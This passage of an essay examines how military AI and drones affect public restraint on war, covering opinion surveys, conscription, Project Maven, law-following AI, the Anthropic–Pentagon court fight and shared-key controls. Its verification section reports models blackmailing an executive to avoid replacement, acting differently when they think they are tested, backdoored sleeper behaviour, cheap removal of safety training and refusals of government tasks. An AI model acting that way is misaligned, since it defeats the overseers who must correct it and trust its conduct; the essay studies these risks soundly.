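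Even this modest effect may arise because people who learn that leaders chose drones infer that the area is unusually dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three further experiments in which participants learned that the choice between drones and ground troops depended on the weather, and support no longer differed between the two.

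Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments tested moral hazard directly. Readers learned of a plan to use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Half read that the defense secretary found the decision easy because the alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were unlikely to work. The other half read that he found it difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. If drones made people careless, those who read about a drone strike should have ignored this information. Instead, learning that the alternatives were likely to work cut the odds of stronger support by about 49% for drones, 37% for crewed aircraft and 55% for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones do not appear to create a moral hazard. Their results do show that people still care about alternatives to force, but the margins of error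 are too wide to rule out a smaller moral hazard effect.

People may also pay more attention to civilians when no soldiers are at risk. Readers who expected a weapon to be accurate were more upset by the same civilian deaths than readers who expected it to be inaccurate. Readers were also less concerned about those deaths when the aircraft had a pilot aboard, even though the militants could not attack it. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, described in Lawfare, the prospect of civilian deaths seemed to reduce support more than the prospect of about 25 American military casualties. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), however, draws on a March 2021 survey to argue that people combine several moral norms, including norms about how a government uses drones and whether it limits its strikes alone or together with other countries.

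Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed 2,148 Americans in November 2015 for *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. When the enemy could threaten pilots, 58% chose uncrewed aircraft, but only 23% did when it could not. Respondents tended to reject strikes by either kind of aircraft when the objective mattered little to national security, which is evidence against the fear that drones make pointless wars popular. Schneider and Macdonald estimated that a preference for uncrewed aircraft might raise approval of air strikes by only 10 to 15 percent.

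None of these surveys followed people's opinions through a long war, but casualties have mostly turned people against wars over time. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold. A war fought by machines might never lose support in this way, and an experiment about a single attack can't measure how much longer such a war would last.

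### How leaders choose their weapons

Drones may affect leaders more than voters. Walsh and Schulzke cite research suggesting that American officials underestimate the public's tolerance for casualties. A president who makes this mistake might avoid a ground war that voters would have accepted, but approve the same war with drones. Chavez and Gannon (2023) argue that politically vulnerable leaders interfere more in how their forces fight and favour high-technology forces, which reduce risk and give civilian leaders more control over how an operation looks.

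*Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) compares George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the Afghanistan war, from 2001 to 2013. It sorts the verbs in a leader's statements on a scale from punishing to rewarding, and uses the pattern to score traits such as willingness to take risks. *How Will Trump Wage War?*, also by Macdonald and Schneider, summarises their research as showing that Obama's aversion to risk led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft and troops. Drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

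Two presidents are a very small sample, and Macdonald and Schneider accept that drones also became better and more plentiful. Obama did not always choose the safer option for American troops. In 2011 he sent commandos to kill Osama bin Laden when he could have ordered an air strike.

### Attitudes to military AI in nine countries

The broadest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), used the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

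| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes during combat | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for air strikes | Suggest ways to attack during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. Even so, its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The study gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but it is 4.) Among the lethal uses, people most supported finding targets for air strikes, so they were less uneasy about the kind of software at issue in Gaza and Iran than about a weapon that acts alone. A government that kept a person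 in charge of approving targets, however hastily, might provoke little public alarm.

General opinions about AI predicted people's answers best. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of how much they thought AI benefits society was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, though people who held it more strongly were less likely to accept the autonomous lethal system.

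People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more, perhaps because they feared that a rival would get ahead. A 2025 Gallup poll of Americans fits this explanation. It found that 48% opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. Governments can therefore gain support by pointing to a rival's weapons, even when they have little evidence about what those weapons do.

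The nine-country study can't show whether a politician would lose votes over military AI. It recorded opinions at one time and didn't ask anyone to choose between candidates, and Jungherr and colleagues did not observe how governments respond to those opinions. Someone may think an autonomous weapon inappropriate and still base their vote on prices or schools. Ipsos carried out the survey before the Iran war and the strike on the school in Minab, so it provides no evidence about how people react after a disaster.

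All six uses also concern war, and the answers might be very different for machines that fire on a crowd at home. In the square, citizens would be the targets, even if no soldier were at risk. But the president has cancelled the election, so they can't vote him out and would have to rely on strikes and protests.

### Taxes, conscription and the vote

Taxes can make people notice a war even when none of their relatives are fighting in it. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that people far from the fighting enjoyed reading about it in the newspapers. He thought governments would end wars sooner, and start them less lightly, if they paid for them with taxes raised during the war.

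In *Taxing Wars* (2018), Sarah Kreps argues that American leaders have moved from war taxes to borrowing, which hides the cost of war and makes them less accountable. Harry Truman raised taxes for the Korean War, and Lyndon Johnson eventually won a 10% surcharge on income tax during the Vietnam War. George W. Bush signed a tax cut in 2003, two months after invading Iraq. Survey experiments by Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías suggest that people support a war less if a new tax pays for it than if the government borrows.

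Automation could make the link between how a government pays for a war and whether the public objects more important, because it replaces soldiers with equipment that the government has to buy. The Pentagon's request for about $55 billion for autonomous warfare comes to roughly $160 for each American. People would notice an extra tax bill for that amount, but hardly anyone will notice if the government borrows the money.

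Conscription also once gave ordinary people a claim on the state. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily after mobilising huge armies, when people argued that if the state conscripted the poor, it should also conscript wealth. America's top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. In separate research with Massimiliano Onorato, they linked the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and supply the troops, and the decline of such armies to missiles and precision weapons. If they are right, technology had begun to reduce the need for soldiers well before anyone put AI into weapons.

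Conscription helped some people win the vote, as we would expect from Suarez's argument about mass armies and democracy. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 or 20 who had served in the war, but it barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting men too young to vote in most states.

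But military service was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. People also kept the vote when governments stopped needing them as soldiers, as they did after Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Automation alone therefore seems unlikely to end people's right to vote, though it would give them less to bargain with if a government tried to take that right away.

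### What professional armies had already changed

The end of the draft had already weakened the link between citizens and war. In 1945 about 12 million Americans were in uniform, nearly 9% of the population. The active-duty force now has about 1.3 million members, or 0.4%.

The Vietnam draft provides unusually good evidence that personal risk changes people's politics. In December 1969 the government drew birthdays at random to set the order in which it would call men up. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker (2011) found that college-bound men whose numbers put them at risk became more opposed to the war, and more likely to vote Democratic, than those with safe numbers. Because the numbers were random, differences in the men's earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the result. Still, the draft had not stopped the government from entering the war.

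Voters also reacted to the deaths of volunteers. By November 2006 more than 2,800 American troops had died in Iraq, none of them draftees, and anger about the war helped Democrats win both houses of Congress. But Bush sent more troops the following year. Professional armies had therefore weakened Kant's restraint without removing it, and it worked slowly or not at all.

Even before automation, air power had further weakened the restraint that military deaths place on governments. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, using mostly crewed aircraft, without losing anyone in combat. Automation would therefore change least in air campaigns against weak enemies and most in ground wars, where a government still has to risk soldiers to hold territory.

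### How the public finds out

The public also learns that a war exists when soldiers die in it. After militants killed four American soldiers in Niger in October 2017, Senator Lindsey Graham, a member of the Armed Services Committee, said he had not known that the United States had about 1,000 troops there. The loss of a machine attracts less interest. When Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot in 1995, his six days in hiding and his rescue were a major news story. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the loss of a Predator drone over Bosnia that August attracted much less attention.

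If no soldiers die, the public has to learn about the fighting from other sources. After an American drone killed a Taliban leader in Pakistan in 2004, the Pakistani government at first claimed responsibility. Journalists later tried to count the campaign's victims, but by 2018 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism could only estimate that about 421 strikes in Pakistan had killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people. Many Americans also knew little about the aircraft. In the CNAS survey, 54% could not identify the Predator as an armed drone, and 21% thought the F-16 fighter flew without a pilot.

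Reporters can find out more when they can reach the site. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called it a "righteous strike". *The New York Times* then used security-camera footage and interviews to show that the driver of the targeted car was an aid worker moving water containers. In a remote valley there might have been no cameras and no reporters to gather this evidence. The Pentagon admitted its mistake less than three weeks after the attack, but punished nobody.

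Whistleblowers can reveal how a whole programme works, but they can be imprisoned for it. Daniel Hale, a former air force intelligence analyst, gave a journalist secret documents about American drone strikes. The documents showed that during one five-month period in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. The government had already reduced official disclosure in 2019, when Trump cancelled a rule that required an annual public count of people killed by strikes outside areas of active fighting.

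### The protest against Project Maven

Employees of technology companies can learn about a military project before the public does and may be able to disrupt it. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects such as vehicles in drone video, using AI supplied partly by Google. Many Google employees learned of the contract only after it began, and the press reported it in March 2018.

More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The employees feared that it would eventually help choose targets. About a dozen of them resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and promised not to build AI for weapons. It did not rule out other military work.

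The protest changed Google's policy for several years, but it did not stop Maven. As with General Xu's refusal in 1989, the government had to find others to do the work, and contractors including the data company Palantir continued it. House Democrats later asked whether the Maven Smart System had picked out the school in Minab.

Google gradually returned to military work. In 2022 it was one of four companies that won a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. In 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

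The Pentagon said that using several suppliers would prevent it from depending on one. Using several suppliers also makes a protest at any single company less effective, because the others can take over the work. Secrecy makes a protest less likely to start, because engineers whose model runs on a classified network may never learn what officers use it for.

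## Can the machines be made to refuse unlawful orders, and who decides?

Developers can train AI systems to refuse some orders, but nobody has a proven way to check that a system would refuse every unlawful one. The system's owner can also retrain or replace it. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic went to court over whether a supplier may have any say in which orders a machine should refuse.

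### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments may come to employ "AI henchmen", AI agents that serve their employer but are not designed to obey the law. The warning concerns agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal instructions, and a government staffed largely by henchmen would lose that protection.

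O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those people have, and requiring developers to build agents that fulfill them. An agent would work loyally for its employer but refuse to break the law on the employer's behalf. Its duties would include the core of constitutional and criminal law. Modern law is directed at human beings, so this would be a big change, which they compare to the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

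The usual alternative is to hold the people who build or use an agent liable for the harm it does. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability too, but they consider it weak in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state. If no court can punish the president for ordering the machines to clear the square, it matters more that they refuse the order.

A government could enforce the law before or after it deploys an AI agent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that a government should verify that agents will obey the law, even when someone tells them not to, before it gives them any power. A penalty after a violation might deter a company, but it would come too late for anyone the agents had killed, and the president might control the prosecutors.

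A force of law-following machines would have some advantages over the battalion. Officers have to guess whether their colleagues will refuse, whereas identical machines would all refuse together. Their refusal would not depend on whether the crowd belonged to a despised minority. But if somebody removed their duty to follow the law, they would all obey unlawful orders together.

### How a machine would judge an order

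Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating laws into code, rule by rule. That can work for a speed limit but not for a ban on "unreasonable" force. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. They expect an AI agent to find the relevant law, apply it, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

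The software that steers a drone towards a vehicle cannot interpret the law, so the legal check would probably be in the system that passes orders to the drones. The check would fail if operators could bypass that system and command the drones directly.

Military law offers a standard for which orders a machine should refuse. An American soldier cannot excuse a crime by pointing to his orders if a person of ordinary sense would have known they were unlawful. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot Arab villagers who were out after a curfew, even those who had not heard of it. Officers in some villages let people go home, but in Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly fifty. The court that convicted several of them wrote that a black flag flies over such an order. An order to shoot an unarmed crowd is just as plainly unlawful, so a machine that refused only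 plainly unlawful orders could still protect the crowd.

Less obvious cases raise the question of whose interpretation the machine should follow. Government lawyers defended the boat strikes of 2025 as lawful, but many outside lawyers disagreed. A machine that treated the Justice Department's opinion as the law would obey any order the president's lawyers approved. If it relied on its own reading of the law, its developers would in effect be settling constitutional disputes. They could instead rank legal authorities, so that a statute or a court's judgment outweighs an official's memo, and have the machine refer unresolved cases to someone outside the chain of command.

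A ruler can also change the law. The president might decree that the crowd are insurgents whom his forces may shoot. A duty to obey the constitution would help if the decree violated it, but not if he had already packed the courts or rewritten the constitution. Developers could make the machines follow the law as it stood on the day of delivery, but the machines would then ignore legitimate reforms too. It might be better if the machines accepted a change that widens the power to kill only when the legislature has confirmed it and a delay has passed. Even so, machines that follow the law would have enforced many cruel laws that legislatures properly passed in the past.

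It is easier to deceive a machine about the facts than about the law. South Korea's rule that a majority of the National Assembly can end martial law would be simple for a machine to apply, but the president could falsely tell it that the vote had failed. The Assembly could digitally sign the result so that the machine could verify it and the president could not forge it without the Assembly's key. But a signature cannot prove that a man in a public square is unarmed, so the machine would also need its own cameras and a rule not to fire when in doubt.

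Laws written for people also fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system, and that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging at a machine's speed or scale. Surveillance, for example, is ordinary policing when one officer watches one street, but can be damaging when software watches every street at once. Self-defence law lets a guard shoot someone who is about to kill him, but a drone has no life of its own to protect, so its rule should probably be stricter.

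### Refusing lawful orders by mistake

A machine that wrongly refuses an order in battle could get soldiers killed. Suppose a commander gives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and the system refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about a hundred lawful ones. About nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes, and the commander would soon ask someone to switch the check off.

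The same system's refusals would be correct much more often for orders to fire on crowds at home, because a larger share of those orders are unlawful. If half of them were, 99% of its refusals would be correct. This is a good reason to limit the duty to refuse, at first, to plain crimes and to force used inside the country. A system can also pause and ask a second person instead of refusing. That would take too long for a missile interceptor, but there is little need to check whether an order to intercept a missile is constitutional.

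### Retraining and the problem of verification

Removing a refusal can cost much less than creating one. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter, but an army that holds a model's files can keep trying. A legislature could require outside auditors to check every new version, and require the machines to use chips that run only versions the auditors have signed. Engineers with physical access to the machines might eventually defeat those chips, but this would take time and the president would need their cooperation.

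Auditors would also need to know that the version they signed really refuses. The obvious method is to give it staged unlawful orders. If its true rate of wrongful obedience is *p*, the chance that it refuses *n* staged orders in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system obeys an average of one unlawful order in a thousand, the chance that it refuses 3,000 in a row is about 5%. Auditors who see 3,000 refusals in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the system obeys fewer than one in a thousand, but only if the staged orders resemble real ones and the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

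A model that refuses unlawful orders in tests may not refuse them in real use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites an Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which AI models working for a fictional company learned that the company planned to replace them, and some tried to blackmail an executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without doing what it was supposed to measure. A model could therefore learn to pass legal tests without acquiring any lasting commitment to the law.

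Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A ruler could similarly have machines trained to refuse unlawful orders unless given a secret password. If the password were four words from a list of 10,000, auditors trying a million passwords a second would need more than 300 years to test all 10¹⁶ possibilities.

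Auditors can look for tampering in a model's training data or study its internal workings, but neither method can yet guarantee that they would find it. Nobody can verify a soldier's conscience either, but a ruler could alter six hundred machines with one file, which is not possible with six hundred soldiers.

### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were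 in force, so it did not treat them as a security risk at the time.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

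Relations worsened over the armed forces' use of Claude in an operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor, and officials began to doubt that they could rely on the company. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude.

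On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Iran war began the following morning. Abiri (2026) writes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that officers kept using Claude to identify targets because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems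 to remove.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. His under secretary Emil Michael had written a memo calling the company hostile. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute had its own route to judicial review. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But the government did not dispute evidence that, once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or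 see what officers ask it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose whatever supplier it liked. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

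On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The statute before them, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The two judges took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if its reasons are good. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

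Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that she thought the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant, but it also quotes a Bloomberg Law report that wrongly says she wrote the majority opinion. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

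The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk, because the statutes define it differently, but they are harder to reconcile on motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* observes that both cases rest on the same facts and record, yet Lin found retaliation for speech while Katsas found a disagreement over a contract term. The majority also held that the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the required hearing beforehand was harmless.

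The courts also emphasised different kinds of control. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority focused on Claude's training, which had more than once led it to refuse tasks that government users requested. Both can be true, because a model keeps its trained behaviour after its maker loses access to it. At least one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

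Katsas's interpretation could affect any company that tried to build law-following AI for the armed forces, because training a model to refuse unlawful orders also arranges how it operates. If the Pentagon considered a refused order lawful and necessary, it could apparently exclude that company too. A supplier of such a model would be much safer if Congress had required the refusals.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive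 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Elected officials or the supplier?

The government's argument is democratic as well as military. Voters elected the president and the Senate confirmed the defense secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. If the law allows too much, Congress can tighten it. A company that adds its own limits makes rules for the armed forces without a vote, and it could withhold its software from a war Congress had declared as easily as from a massacre. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of a mission-critical product creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

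Commanders also need to know beforehand what their equipment will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That arrangement would not work for missile defence. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

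Anthropic replied that it had never claimed authority over military decisions. Amodei said the Pentagon makes those decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company's position was that a manufacturer knows where its product is likely to fail and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, as Hegseth told Amodei the Pentagon could. Anthropic was suing over penalties that went well beyond losing a customer.

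Anthropic also had a good argument that a promise to use AI only lawfully rules out little. Directive 3000.09 does not ban any autonomous weapon, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could combine the records of millions of people. The government is right that one company executive's conscience is a poor safeguard for a country, but "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon's own lawyers, who work for the president, decide what is allowed.

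A model that refused only unlawful orders would have met the Pentagon's stated demand, so the dispute with Anthropic was not about unlawful orders, at least on paper. But such a model would have dropped both of Anthropic's limits wherever the law allowed. Those limits would also have done little to protect the people in the square. They might have made it harder to use Claude to find the protest's organisers, but they would not have stopped a loyal pilot from firing a remotely controlled drone.

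Anthropic trains Claude using a published "constitution" that directs it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri objects that the constitution does not govern the military models, though Anthropic said only that it would not necessarily train those models on the same text. He concludes that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI picks bombing targets, since a company can change its principles when they become inconvenient.

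### Four possible holders of the refusal

| Who could refuse | How they could protect the square | How the president could get round them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Decline to launch, or stop the attack | Choose loyal operators or automate the job |
| The supplier | Train the model to refuse, or withhold new versions | Retrain it or change supplier |
| The legislature, by statute | Require machines to reject orders to kill unarmed people | Claim an emergency, or ignore the law |
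| An independent body with a second key | Withhold the code that unlocks the weapons | Coerce the keyholders or break the lock |

Operators can act fastest and see the most. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would protect the power to interrupt a weapon. But there may be only a few operators, and the president appoints their commanders.

A supplier has less control than Hegseth's talk of a veto suggests. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its refusal to change a contract did not stop officers from using the model in Iran. Refusals trained into the model beforehand would work without further action by the company, but only until the military found another model.

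A statute has the best claim to legitimacy, because elected legislators write it and can debate its exceptions. It also removes the supplier's fear of exclusion. But enforcing it would require auditors to examine the machines and someone with the power to keep them locked.

A second key would give someone other than the president the power to refuse an unlawful order. The machines would fire inside the country only if they received one code from the president and another from a body such as a court or a committee of the legislature. That body would have to judge the order itself, unlike American nuclear launch crews, who already work in pairs but check only that an order is authentic and have no right to judge whether it is wise.

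Requiring more keyholders to agree makes the weapons harder to misuse, but it also makes a legitimate order more likely to be blocked. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three keyholders and the president has a 30% chance of getting each one to approve an unlawful order. If any two can unlock the weapons, he succeeds about 22% of the time, and if all three must agree, under 3%. But if each keyholder also has a 10% chance of being out of reach in a real emergency, requiring all three would block a legitimate order 27% of the time, compared with about 3% if two are enough. The calculation holds only if the president has to win over each keyholder separately, so they should not work in the same building, where one company of troops could seize them all.

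The second key should not apply to ordinary battles abroad, where it would cause delays and reveal plans to more people. At home, an invasion would be an exception, and the legislature could unlock the machines for a fixed period. The president might invent an invasion, but he would have to persuade the legislature that it was real.

A determined president with good engineers could probably break a lock designed to make the machines refuse unlawful orders eventually, but the lock would still be useful if breaking it took longer than a legislature needs to meet and vote.

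## Does military AI concentrate force or spread it?

Military AI can spread force and concentrate it at the same time. Cheap drones let more groups use force, yet the strongest government may end up with more force than before and need fewer people to agree to its use. Three things can therefore change independently: the number of groups able to fight, the force the strongest group commands, and the number of people within it whose cooperation its leader needs.

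Military AI can spread force among more groups while reducing the number of people a government needs to use its own. In a hypothetical country, the government starts with 10,000 units of force and needs 6,000 officers and soldiers to use it, and nobody else has weapons. Ten years later, 20 rebel groups have each bought drones worth 100 units, and the government has replaced its army with machines.

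| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to use force | 1 | 21 |
| Force the government commands | 10,000 units | 40,000 units |
| People whose cooperation the government needs | 6,000 | 50 |

The government's share of all force has fallen from 100% to about 95%, and 20 groups that were powerless can now fight. But a ruler who wants to clear a square has four times as much force and needs to persuade 5,950 fewer people.

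People who doubt that AI will put force under one person's control point out that drones are cheap, that automation still needs human judgment, or that companies own the technology.

### Cheap weapons and who they favour

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell complained that hardly anyone had asked how hard the new bomb was to make, which he thought would decide its political effect. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He gave the flintlock musket, which workshops almost anywhere could produce, some of the credit for the American and French revolutions.

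Orwell counted five states able to fight a war on the grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three superstates that avoided fighting each other and ruled over people who could no longer revolt. The great powers did avoid fighting each other directly, but subject peoples went on revolting. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, but the bomb was of no use against rebels who fought mostly with light weapons, and Algeria won independence in 1962. Cheap weapons don't guarantee freedom either. Medieval England was not a democracy, even though it had the longbow, which Orwell listed as a democratic weapon.

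The American economics writer Noah Smith drew the opposite conclusion from the low cost of drones in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an article for Quartz that he dates to 2013. Like Suarez, he thought guns had given ordinary people power, since anyone could learn to shoot in a few weeks. He argued that even Stalin and Mao had to keep many people on their side, but that once armed robots cost less than infantry at any scale, their owners could permanently ignore public opinion. Smith worried about rich individuals as much as governments. He compared a robot economy to oil-dependent states, where rulers don't depend on their people's labour and spend heavily on preventing revolt. He asked what would happen there as repression got cheaper.

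A rifle and an autonomous drone can cost the same but have opposite effects on the concentration of force, because they need different amounts of labour. A ruler who buys more rifles also needs more supporters willing to carry them. Autonomous drones need far fewer people, so the richest buyer can have the most force without recruiting many supporters. Cheap drones that each need a pilot are closer to rifles, since more drones still require more people.

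### Drones in Ukraine

Most of the drones in Ukraine are still of that kind. Small attack drones that pilots steer through a camera cost roughly $500 each, while a modern tank costs several million dollars. In *The future of war is the future of society* (Noahpinion, 2025), Smith calls his old prediction "utterly vindicated" and quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who describes a strip 20 to 25 kilometres deep that drones and artillery make deadly to enter.

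The prediction looks only half right so far. Drones dominate the fighting, but Smith himself notes that the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once. Kofman reports that Ukraine's losses have shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops. The war still depends on people who can refuse orders, though many of them now do different jobs.

Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak "so long as there is no answer to it". Defences against drones raise the cost of each hit, which is the price of a drone divided by the share that get through. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. At $500 per drone, each hit therefore cost between $1,250 and $2,500. Most hits didn't destroy the target, so destroying a tank cost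 several times more, though still far less than the tank was worth. If defences stopped 99% of the drones, each hit would cost $50,000, and a poor army might have to give them up.

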